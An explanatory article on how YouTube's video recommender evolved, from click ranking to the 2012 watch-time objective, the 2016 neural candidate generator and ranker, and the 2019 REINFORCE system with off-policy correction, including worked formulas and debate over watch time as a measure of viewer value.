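# YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and the move from clicks to long-term user value

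## How a video recommender chooses and learns

YouTube's recommender is the software that chooses which videos a viewer sees on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel beside a playing video. Google, YouTube's owner, first trained it to get clicks, then added watch time (the minutes people spend watching) in 2012 and predicted answers to satisfaction surveys later. By early 2019 part of the recommender also used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes that part, which is named after the learning algorithm it adapts. The researchers framed the goal as each user's long-term satisfaction and judged their live experiments mainly by minutes watched. People dispute whether YouTube's recommendations radicalized viewers,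 and whether training on long-term reward gives a recommender an incentive to change what people want.

Abril (2019), in *YouTube Nears Major Milestone Amid Emphasis on Subscriptions*, reported nearly 2 billion monthly logged-in users in February 2019, the month Chen and colleagues presented their paper. YouTube's press page now gives only "billions", but the research firm WARC Media estimates the monthly audience at about 2.6 billion, according to Advanced Television's *YouTube worth $40bn to advertisers but growth decelerating* (2026). The press page also lists more than 20 billion uploaded videos as of April 2025 and over 20 million new ones on an average day. In *From the YouTube CEO*, his priorities for 2025, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, reported over 1 billion hours of viewing a day on television sets alone.

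The share of that viewing that starts with a recommendation is less certain. In a September 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company, wrote that recommendations drive more viewing than channel subscriptions or search, but he gave no number. A figure of 70% of watch time also circulates, and *EmoTrack* (2026), a paper on an app for reflecting on one's online habits, repeats it.

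### One visit to the homepage

When a viewer opens YouTube, the page has to load at once with a few dozen videos chosen from billions. A model elaborate enough to judge a video well is too slow to score the whole catalogue, so engineers split the work in two. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how YouTube did this with a candidate generator that picks out videos that might suit the viewer and a separate ranker that scores and orders them. The generator cuts the catalogue to hundreds of videos, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*.

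The generator can be fast because its method is crude. In the system of Chen and colleagues, it turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, stores a similar list for every video, and looks up the videos whose numbers best match the viewer's. Those numbers depend on patterns across viewers. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan gets jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The ranker can examine each video more closely because it processes only the shortlist.

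YouTube runs many candidate generators side by side, and the REINFORCE system was one of them. Its picks went into a common pool, where a separate ranking model scored them before any reached a viewer. The REINFORCE system therefore influenced which videos the ranker could choose from but did not make the final selection, which limits how much of YouTube's behavior can be attributed to it.

The same basic design is still standard, though the numbers vary. *OneShot* (2026) describes a typical funnel that narrows billions of items to a few thousand, then to dozens. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform that first narrows its pool to several million videos and finally delivers 10 to 20. YouTube has added a pre-ranking stage between candidate generation and ranking, according to *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025).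 *UniPinRec* (2026) reports that Pinterest instead trained one model to do both candidate generation and ranking.

The viewer finally sees a slate, the set of videos that appear together on one page. They may click on one, several or none. Because the videos compete for attention, whether the viewer clicks on one depends partly on which others are next to it.

The system then records which videos it recommended, which of them the viewer clicked, and how long the viewer watched. Goodrow put the daily intake at over 80 billion "signals", including likes, shares and survey answers. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, new events entered the training data within 24 hours, so clicks from one day helped shape the next day's candidates. A good log also includes how each video came to be on the page. *WatchLens* (Kim, 2026) presents a research platform that attaches the recommending policy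 and the position on the page to every viewing event. Even those details would not have been enough for YouTube's learning method in 2019, which needed the probability with which the earlier system had picked each video. The log combined data from several recommenders, many of which the REINFORCE team did not control.

### Why the log is lopsided

This kind of log holds reactions only to videos that some earlier version of the recommender showed. A recommender trained on it is less likely to show the missing videos, so they tend to stay missing from later logs too.

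Suppose videos A and B are equally good, and one in five viewers shown either video clicks on it. The recommender happens to start by showing A on 90% of visits and B on the other 10%. After 10,000 visits, the log contains 9,000 showings of A with 1,800 clicks, and 1,000 showings of B with 200 clicks. A new model trained to reproduce these clicks will recommend A 90% of the time, because A received 90% of them, and the next log will have the same split. More data of the same kind will never correct this accidental imbalance.

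Chen and colleagues give the general rule for a recommender that learns from logged rewards without correcting for this. If the earlier system chose video *i* with probability β(*i*), and the video earns a reward *r*(*i*), the new system ends up choosing it with probability

$$\pi(i) = \frac{r(i)\,\beta(i)}{\sum_j r(j)\,\beta(j)}$$

A and B have equal rewards, so the *r* terms cancel and π equals β. If B's reward were twice A's, one round of training would raise B's share from 10% to about 18% (0.2 divided by 1.1). Each round would double B's odds, and B would overtake A on the fourth. This slow correction works only if the recommender picks at random according to its probabilities. If it always showed its top choice, B would get no clicks, and nothing in the log would show that dropping it was a mistake. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "rich get richer".

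Counting clicks per showing helps, since both videos then come out at 20%. But the estimate for B rests on a ninth as much data, so its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, against 0.4 for A. B's estimate can fall well below A's by chance, and once the recommender stops showing B, it gets no new data to correct the estimate. In a catalogue of billions, most videos have as little data as B or less.

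YouTube's engineers were still working on a related problem in 2026. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people give higher ratings to familiar material. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict higher ratings for familiar material, and its recommendations grow repetitive. To correct this, they divide a video's predicted rating by the average predicted rating of videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. YouTube has launched this method, and the researchers report that the share of watch time going to new material rose by 0.83 percentage points. However, the confidence interval printed beside that figure runs from −0.08 to +0.10, which does not include 0.83, so the size of the effect is in doubt.

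### An evening as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a recommender in terms of states, actions and a policy. The **state** is the recommender's current summary of the viewer. In the REINFORCE system, it is a list of numbers that a neural network updates after each event, using the video, the time and the device. The **action** is what the recommender puts forward. Chen and colleagues mostly treat a single video as the action. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), another Google paper, treats the whole slate of videos as one action. The **policy**, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in state *s*.

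After each action, the recommender receives a **reward**, a number that the engineers define. It might be the minutes watched, and in the REINFORCE system it is zero if the viewer doesn't click the recommended video. The viewer has now seen something new, so the state changes and the recommender acts again. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

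The **return** is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. A **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the recommender can offer a highlights reel or a tennis lesson. The viewer would watch the reel for 12 minutes and close the app. They would watch the lesson for only 8 minutes, but it would lead to two more videos, one watched for 10 minutes and the next for 20. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the lesson's return is 8 + 9 + 16.2, or 33.2, against 12 for the reel. With γ at 0, the lesson's return is only 8, so the reel ranks higher. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.26, so the choice of γ can change which video the recommender shows.

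The **horizon** is how far ahead the sum of rewards runs. Chen and colleagues added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so "long term" in their paper means hours, and a viewer who comes back happier next week adds nothing to the sum. Longer horizons are harder to learn from because many things besides the tennis lesson affect what someone watches a month later, which makes the training signal very noisy. Chen and colleagues discount later rewards to reduce this noise in their estimates. Ie and colleagues also warn that very long horizons cause trouble for any reinforcement learning method.

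The state includes the viewer's interests, which change over time, and the recommender's actions help determine the next state. In principle, the recommender can therefore raise its return either by serving the viewer's existing interests or by moving the viewer toward interests that yield more reward.

### Predicting a response or learning a policy

Most recommenders learn by supervised prediction. Engineers collect pairs of viewer and video from the log, label each pair with the response that followed, such as a click or the number of minutes watched, and train a model to predict the response for new pairs. A separate rule, often plain sorting, turns the predictions into a page. Reinforcement learning trains the policy itself, and it has no correct answers to train on, because the log records how long the viewer stayed with the tennis lesson but not how the reel would have done. Programs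 that learned to play games got around this by playing against themselves in vast numbers of simulated matches. Chen and colleagues judged that nobody could simulate YouTube's viewers realistically enough, so every new observation requires recommending a video to a real person.

How a recommender learns and how far ahead it looks are separate choices. A supervised model can look far ahead if engineers train it to predict next month's viewing, while a reinforcement learner with γ set to 0 is as myopic as any click predictor, meaning that it optimizes only the immediate response. Ie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practical recommenders were largely myopic. They argued that a recommender could accept a little less engagement now to probe a viewer's interests or improve satisfaction later. Real systems also mix supervised and reinforcement learning. The model of He and colleagues, which YouTube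 uses to generate candidates, learns to predict the videos that people clicked, as a supervised model would, but a hand-designed reward determines how much each click counts.

### Testing a change on live viewers

To find out whether a new version is better, engineers run an A/B test: they give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the averages. Because the groups are random, a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the change. The comparison must also be fair in other ways. When He and colleagues added their model's picks to the candidate pool, they gave the best existing generator the same number of extra places in the comparison group, so that a larger pool could not explain any gain.

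A new version of a recommender that learns from logs usually serves only a small share of users, so it learns almost entirely from data the old version collected. Chen and colleagues had to work around this when they tested whether partly random recommendations would produce better training data. They divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. One model learned from the large group and a small group, both of which received ordinary recommendations. The second model learned from the large group and the remaining small group, which received partly random ones. Both models had the same amount of data, but only the second had data from randomized pages.

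The gains in such tests are small in percentage terms. The largest increase in watch time that Chen and colleagues report is 0.85%. Views of long videos rose 0.80% in the test by He and colleagues, and *NEXT* (2026), from a short-video platform with about 100 million users, reports 0.53% more watch time. Each test used as its baseline a production system that engineers had already tuned heavily. The measurement firm Digital i put average YouTube viewing in 2025 at 99.1 minutes a day per account across 20 markets, according to Telecompaper's *YouTube daily viewing time exceeds Netflix in 2025*. An extra 0.85% would add about 50 seconds a day per account. The same percentage of the billion hours watched daily on television sets would be 8.5 million hours a day.

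*When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) makes a similar estimate for another video platform. With 500 million users each getting 52 recommendations a month, a gain of 0.71 minutes per recommendation would add 308 million viewing hours a month if everyone responded as the people in the experiment did.

YouTube's scale also makes such small effects measurable. If the standard deviation of daily viewing across people is about equal to the average, an experiment needs some 8 million people in each group for a difference of 0.1% to reach twice its standard error. Those groups would make up less than 1% of YouTube's audience.

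Running an experiment for a long time is harder than finding enough people for it. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments for days, which was long enough to detect immediate changes in viewing but too short to show how a recommender affects its audience over a year. Netflix studies longer-term effects with holdback tests, which keep a small fraction of members on an old version while everyone else receives each improvement as it arrives. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) uses one such test from 2025. The test measures the combined effect of all the changes made during the period, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

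## From clicks to watch time, 2012 to 2016

When YouTube's engineers began building a recommender in 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Goodrow recalled on YouTube's blog that few people watched those videos and that most viewing began with a search or a link from another site.

Davidson, Liebald and colleagues described the personalized system that followed in *The YouTube video recommendation system* (2010). It treated two videos as related if the same people watched both within a short period, usually a day. Raw counts would have made the biggest hits look related to everything, so the system corrected for popularity. In its simplest form, the score for videos *i* and *j* was

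$$r(i,j) = \frac{c_{ij}}{c_i\,c_j}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of sessions that include both videos, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers that include each one. Suppose a tennis clip appears in 1,000 sessions. Of these, 50 also include a serving lesson that appears in 500 sessions overall, and 200 include a pop song that appears in a million. The song shares more sessions with the clip, but the lesson scores 500 times higher.

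To fill a homepage, the system started from videos the viewer had watched or liked, then collected related videos and videos related to those. It ranked the results by quality, fit with the viewer's taste, and variety. People clicked on these recommendations about twice as often as on the site's most-viewed videos. Davidson and colleagues already knew that a click was weak evidence of interest, so they also counted "long" clicks, which led the viewer to watch a substantial part of the video.

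When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was still using machine learning to maximize views, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views soared, but people were moving from one video to the next without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If a viewer tried four such videos before finding the real footage, the system counted all five views as successes, though a better recommender would have needed only one.

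### The 2012 change

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He tells the story in *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's book on corporate goal-setting, *Measure What Matters* (2018). The argument over the idea took six months. Many people at Google disliked it because Google Search is designed to send people to another site as fast as possible. The change would also cut views, the number creators cared about most. YouTube then showed ads only before a video started, so fewer starts would mean less revenue, at least at first.

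YouTube announced the new policy in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which appeared on its UK creator blog on March 12. The company wrote that the system had until then served videos based on how many clicks they received. Time watched would now be the leading indicator, though YouTube would still look at clicks. Goodrow dates the launch to March 15.

In August Eric Meyerson, YouTube's head of creator marketing communications, explained the reasons for the change on YouTube's blog. He wrote that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave cleavage thumbnails as an example. In October YouTube also began adjusting its search rankings to favor videos that kept people watching. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported this as a continuation of the August policy.

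Views fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider that the drop came in a single day and that he panicked until he saw that YouTube had as many visitors as before and that watch time was rising. Even if total watch time had only held steady, 20% fewer views would mean 25% more time per view. Some creators phoned to say that YouTube was broken. One had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and said he could no longer pay his mortgage.

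The size of the gain in watch time is harder to establish. Meyerson wrote that viewing time rose immediately but gave no figure. Business Insider, citing Adweek, put average watch time in May 2012 at four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. That period includes ten months before the launch, so the increase can't be attributed to the new ranking alone. YouTube told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since 2012, but over several years, new viewers, new devices and a larger catalogue would have raised viewing under almost any ranking rule. The fall in views is better evidence of the new ranking's effect, because it was sudden and went against the trend. It shows that the change strongly affected what people clicked on, but not whether they were happier.

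### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, at a leadership meeting in Los Angeles, YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. According to The Information, staff learned that the target would outrank other measures, including revenue, and guide every major decision. A billion hours was about a fifth of the time the world spent watching television each day. YouTube had reported 4 billion hours a month that August, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal required growth of more than 60% a year for four years.

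The target shaped the engineers' daily work. In *Stretch*, Goodrow recalls that the company never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. His team looked for changes that would increase it by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 it found about 150 of them. If each had added only 0.2% and the gains had compounded, they would have raised viewing by 35%. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in February 2014, calls the goal "a religion at YouTube" in the same chapter. She kept it, though she feared that such a black-and-white target could do harm if the company managed it badly.

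YouTube passed a billion hours of daily watch time in the fall of 2016, ahead of schedule, and Goodrow announced it the following February in *You know what's cool?*. The company told Reuters in November 2017 that recommendations drove 70% of watch time, up from 40% in early 2014, according to the report in Arab News. People still cite the 70% figure from 2017.

### The neural recommender of 2016

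Covington, Adams and their colleague Emre Sargin published the first detailed account of how YouTube trained a recommender for watch time. The candidate generator and the ranker were separate neural networks trained on different labels.

The candidate generator treats recommendation as classification. An image classifier might decide whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, and the generator decides which of millions of videos a person will watch next. With *u* for the viewer's list of numbers and $v_i$ for the list that belongs to video *i*, Covington and Adams define the probability that the next video watched is *i* as

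$$P(i \mid u) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot u}}$$

The product $v_i \cdot u$ is large when the two lists match well. If there were only three videos, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the lists so that the videos people watched get higher probabilities. Summing the denominator over millions of videos for every example would take too long, so the network compares each watched video with a sample of others. When a viewer opens the page, the system looks up the best matches without calculating probabilities.

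This stage treated each completed watch as a positive example. A finished one-minute clip counted as much as a finished one-hour lecture, so the stage did not directly favor longer videos. The engineers trained it on viewing across YouTube and in players embedded on other websites, because a system that learned only from its own recommendations would have struggled to surface new videos. This reduced the bias in the logged data but did not correct it mathematically. The engineers also took the same number of examples from each viewer, which kept the heaviest users from dominating the results.

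In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a YouTube speaker said the company had since moved from identifying videos with arbitrary codes to using meaningful ones, so that two volleyball videos share part of their code.

Watch time enters the objective in the ranker, which scores each candidate video by its expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to one viewer). This is the chance of a click multiplied by the average time watched after it. A video that 2% of people click on and then watch for 300 seconds is worth 6 seconds per impression. A misleading video that 10% of people click on but abandon after 15 seconds is worth 1.5 seconds. Training the ranker on watch time instead of clicks would therefore move the misleading video from first to second.

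Covington and Adams predicted watch time by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. They weighted each clicked impression by the seconds watched and gave each unclicked impression a weight of one. *SWaT* (2024), a paper on the same prediction problem, notes that fitting a model directly to the number of seconds works poorly because viewing times are very uneven and include extreme values.

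To see why this works, take *N* impressions that look identical to the model, so that it must assign all of them the same probability *p*. Viewers click on *k* of them and watch for $T_1, \dots, T_k$ seconds. Training chooses *p* to maximize the weighted log-likelihood, which measures how well the model's probabilities fit the data:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i\Big)\log p + (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

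$$\frac{\sum T_i}{p} = \frac{N-k}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum T_i}{N-k}$$

The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. The true average watch time per impression is $E[T] = \sum T_i / N$, and the click rate is $P = k/N$. Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by *N* gives

$$\text{odds} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P} \approx E[T]\,(1+P)$$

When few impressions lead to clicks, *P* is close to zero and the odds are close to the expected watch time. For example, if 20 of 1,000 impressions lead to clicks and those views average 300 seconds, the total watch time is 6,000 seconds. The learned odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1, while the true average is 6.0 seconds per impression. The probability *p* is no longer the chance of a click, since it is 0.86 when only 2% of impressions led to clicks. The network outputs the logarithm of the odds, so the system raises *e* to that output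 to rank the videos.

The error grows with the click rate. If 20% of viewers clicked and watched for 30 seconds each, the true average would again be 6 seconds, but the odds would be 6,000/800, or 7.5. The approximation therefore slightly favors the video with the higher click rate when two videos have the same expected watch time. This bias is tiny at low click rates, and the engineers could have removed it by adding an unclicked copy of each clicked impression, which would make the denominator exactly *N*.

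Covington and Adams tested the ranker on the next day's data, using pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. When a model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the watch time of the clicked one as mispredicted. A model with no hidden layers (the intermediate stages of a neural network) mispredicted 41.6% of watch time, and their largest network mispredicted 34.6%. When they trained the same network with equal weights for clicked and unclicked impressions, its error rose by 4.1%. These figures measure how well the models predicted viewing under an existing recommender. The engineers also ran live A/B tests and used the results to keep adjusting the final ranking formula.

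Expected watch time later became one of several predictions used in ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a typical large video recommender in which one model predicts several behaviors, including clicks and the watch time after a click, and a later stage combines the predictions into a single score.

### Watch time as a measure of value

YouTube argued for watch time on the grounds that viewers' time is valuable to them. A misleading thumbnail can get a click in a second, but it can't easily keep someone watching for ten minutes. Goodrow reasoned that people who stay with a video are probably getting something from it, and that people who keep clicking away are not. Watch time was a sound remedy for misleading thumbnails, and the creator who could no longer pay his mortgage is evidence that it worked.

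YouTube also had a commercial reason to favor watch time. It expected to lose ad revenue at first, but longer viewing gives it more chances to show ads. Streaming services still give both reasons. In *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025) write that their employer, Tubi, wants to guide people to their true interests, and that longer watch time brings more revenue.

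Goodrow's favorite example shows where watch time becomes a doubtful measure of viewer happiness. In *Stretch*, he imagines someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it quickly and precisely in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, and by the end the viewer may or may not be able to tie one. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to show the one-minute video first, but Goodrow wanted the ten-minute one. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. This argument assumes that longer viewing means happier viewers, which is what he needed to show. The viewer who watches seven minutes has spent seven times as long and may still need another video to learn how to tie the bow tie.

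Covington and Adams's formula would often give results consistent with his view. Suppose 10% of the people shown the one-minute tutorial click on it and watch all of it, for an average of 6 seconds per impression. Only 4% click on the comic video, and they watch an average of three minutes before giving up, for 7.2 seconds per impression. The formula ranks the comic video first, even though fewer people choose it and most of them abandon it.

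In August 2012, Meyerson had told creators that making videos longer would not necessarily help, because a longer video has more chances to bore people. That is fair advice against padding, but a video's length still limits the time anyone can spend on a single viewing, as *SWaT* also points out. A one-minute video can get at most 60 seconds of watch time per click, however good it is.

Watch time also doesn't distinguish viewing that people are glad of from viewing they regret. If two people each watch for an hour after midnight and one regrets it the next morning, the log shows an hour for both. YouTube's own engineers came to this view. Jim McFadden, who had built an early version of the "watch next" system, worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and makeup tutorials were a waste, according to the Reuters report in Arab News. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that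 he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube eventually addressed this with valued watch time, which counts only videos that viewers rate highly.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer on the recommendation team, made the same objection more harshly. He told the Guardian in 2018 that "watch time was the priority" and everything else counted as a distraction. He told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the system gave creators an incentive to make whatever kept viewers online, whether or not it helped them, which he argued favored conspiracy videos. Google fired him in 2013. The Guardian reported that the official reason was performance, while Chaslot told KQED that he was fired shortly after he pursued a project on filter bubbles against his manager's advice.

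Goodrow's email and the billion-hour target confirm Chaslot's description of the company's priorities, but his dates are harder to reconcile with Goodrow's account. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, Chaslot writes that he worked on the recommender in 2010 and 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase time spent on YouTube. Goodrow says the team was maximizing views in that period. Perhaps the team saw more views as a way to increase time spent. Chaslot left three years before Covington and Adams published their system, so he can describe YouTube's aims but not how that model behaved.

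A YouTube spokesperson told KQED that the recommender had changed since Chaslot's time and now focused less on maximizing time and more on satisfaction. That reply does not contradict his account of the earlier years. In November 2017, Reuters still described maximizing viewing time as YouTube's main goal. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff.

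Mark Lanier questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal in a Los Angeles court in 2026. Lanier represented a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube, blaming them for her mental health problems. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," Goodrow replied, according to Dawn. He also told jurors that a viewer who keeps scrolling is a sign that the recommender is failing, as The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reported. Lanier pointed to internal documents that cited outside research on the harm of watching too much. Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said the company had added viewing timers and break reminders for that reason.

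The jury found both companies liable for harming her by designing their services to be addictive. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and YouTube has appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict concerns the design of whole services, so it does not establish how much of the harm came from training a recommender on watch time.

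### One response at a time

For each video it might show, the 2016 ranker predicted whether the viewer would click and how long they would then watch that video. It based the prediction on the viewer's past behavior, but did not count anything the viewer might watch afterward. In the earlier tennis example, if both videos were equally likely to get a click, it would rank the highlights reel above the lesson, even though the lesson leads to more viewing.

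In the system that Covington and Adams documented in 2016, the ranker's training label covers only the video that the viewer clicked, which is narrower than what YouTube had told creators it was doing. Meyerson wrote in August 2012 that suggestions favored videos that increased viewing on both the next view and "successive views thereafter", and that YouTube was optimizing for longer sessions. The 2012 system may have done this in some way YouTube never published.

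The engineers' A/B tests did capture longer-term effects than their model predicted. A test that compares total watch time includes whatever people go on to watch, so a team that keeps the winning versions can lengthen sessions even if no single model predicts their length. But such a test measures only what people watch before it ends. *Stretch* describes a decision to stop recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent, so a test that ended then and was judged on watch time alone would have led YouTube to reverse the policy. YouTube kept it because it judged the change was better for viewers, and by three months watch time had recovered and risen.

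## Learning from other recommenders' logs: the REINFORCE system

Paul Covington, first author of the 2016 paper on the neural recommender, was also one of the three lead authors on the REINFORCE paper, and the new system kept much of the earlier design. It was still a candidate generator that matched a list of numbers for the viewer against a list for each of millions of videos, but it changed how much each example counted in training. The 2016 system counted every completed watch once. Chen and colleagues multiplied the influence of each clicked video by the reward that came in over the following hours, then multiplied it again to correct for how often older recommenders had shown that video.

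### From a viewing history to a policy

The state *s* is a list of numbers that starts at zero and changes with every video the viewer clicks. A recurrent neural network, which takes its own previous output as an input, does the updating. Chen and colleagues tried two common designs and settled on a simpler one, the Chaos Free Network, because it was stable and cheap to run. Its update rule is

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_{a_t})$$

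where $u_{a_t}$ is the list of numbers for the video, *W* is a matrix learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes the gates $z_t$ and $i_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the current state and the video. A high *z* preserves what the state already held, and a high *i* lets more of the new video in. Since tanh and the *z* gate can only shrink an entry, any part of the state that new videos don't renew fades toward zero.

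The state does not include recommendations that the viewer ignored, because the researchers assumed that people hardly notice them. Scrolling past ten tennis videos therefore does not change the state.

The policy turns the state into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,s \cdot v_a / T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\,s \cdot v_{a'} / T}}$$

Here $v_a$ is another learned list for video *a*, and *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. This is the same softmax formula as in 2016, but a value of 24% now means that the system should recommend the video 24% of the time, rather than that the viewer has a 24% chance of watching it next. The engineers kept the 2016 shortcuts for training and serving.

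### The REINFORCE gradient

Take a single recommendation first. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, the average reward of the policy is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$$

To improve the policy, engineers repeatedly move θ a little in the direction that raises *J* fastest, which is the gradient ∇*J*. Differentiating gives $\sum_a r(a) \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$, which is useless as it stands, because the sum runs over millions of videos and the reward is known only for those that somebody recommended. The way out is an identity from calculus called the log trick. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

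$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\big]$$

The sum is now an average over the videos that the policy itself recommends. Engineers can estimate it by making recommendations, recording the rewards and averaging. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) follow the same steps in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* and note that the estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy.

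Suppose the policy gives videos A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It recommends C, and the reward is 30 minutes of viewing. In a softmax, the gradient of log π(C) is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for C's score, −0.5 for A's and −0.3 for B's. Multiplying by the reward and a step size of 0.01 raises C's score by 0.24 and lowers A's by 0.15 and B's by 0.09. The probability of C rises from 20% to about 27%. If the viewer had ignored C, the reward would have been zero and no score would have changed. A video's score therefore falls only when other videos earn rewards, not when viewers ignore it.

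The same trick works for a whole evening. The probability of a particular sequence of videos and reactions is a long product, in which some factors come from the policy and the rest from the viewer. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the viewer's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. The method therefore needs no model of how viewers behave. Rewards from before a recommendation also drop out, since the recommendation could not have affected them. What remains is

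$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the return from time *t* on.

For a clicked video, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is also the gradient the 2016 generator would have used to learn to predict that video as the next one watched. If every return is set to 1, the method reduces to training an ordinary classifier. REINFORCE, as used here, therefore trains a classifier on weighted examples, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

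The main alternative was Q-learning, which estimates the value of every possible action and picks the action with the highest value. Chen and colleagues avoided it because such methods can become unstable when a neural network estimates the values, and often need extensive tuning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that Q-learning would have to take a maximum over millions of videos, most of which have little data. He also points out that the YouTube researchers didn't compare the two approaches in an experiment.

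### A return of 4 to 10 hours

YouTube has not published the formula for the reward. Chen and colleagues write that it was "designed to reflect different user activities" and give clicks and watch time as examples of what it might use. They added up the rewards over a window of 4 to 10 hours. If someone clicks on a tennis lesson at 7 p.m., watches until 9 and comes back at 10, a four-hour window covers all of that viewing but not the next day's.

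The windows overlap, so a long documentary watched at nine o'clock adds to the return of every video clicked since five, even though most of those videos didn't lead the viewer to it. A single return is therefore a poor estimate of one video's effect, but over many thousands of viewers these chance additions average out for videos watched by similar people.

The return also affects how much influence each viewer has. If it is roughly the number of minutes watched, a click by someone who stays for five hours has ten times the influence of a click by someone who stays for thirty minutes. In 2016, YouTube's engineers limited the influence of heavy viewers by taking an equal number of examples from each viewer. Chen and colleagues describe no such safeguard, though the unpublished reward formula may contain one.

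No live experiment in the paper shows that looking hours ahead helped. Both groups in each test used the same reward function, so the tests could not measure the effect of a shorter or longer window. Rawat notes that the researchers also did not test the effect of the discount factor, and that their simulations leave out the viewer's state. The measured gains therefore support the changes in how the system learned from its logs, but they are much weaker evidence for the paper's motivating idea that a recommender should plan ahead.

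### Why the log gives the wrong gradient

The gradient formula is valid only if the policy being trained chose the videos, which was not the case in YouTube's log. The team collected data every several hours and updated the policy many times before deploying a new version, so even the generator's own data came from an older policy. Other recommenders with very different policies also contributed to the log.

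Write β for the behavior policy, the mixture of recommenders that produced the data. If the learner simply averages over the log, it computes

$$\sum_a \beta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

This is the gradient of $\sum_a \beta(a)\, r(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$. The policy that maximizes that expression gives each video a probability proportional to *r*(*a*)β(*a*), which explains the "rich get richer" rule for lopsided logs.

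Chen and colleagues tested this on ten imaginary items with rewards from 1 to 10. Their old policy favored the worst items, choosing item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55. Working out the formulas gives these probabilities, in percent:

| Item (and its reward) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 18.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
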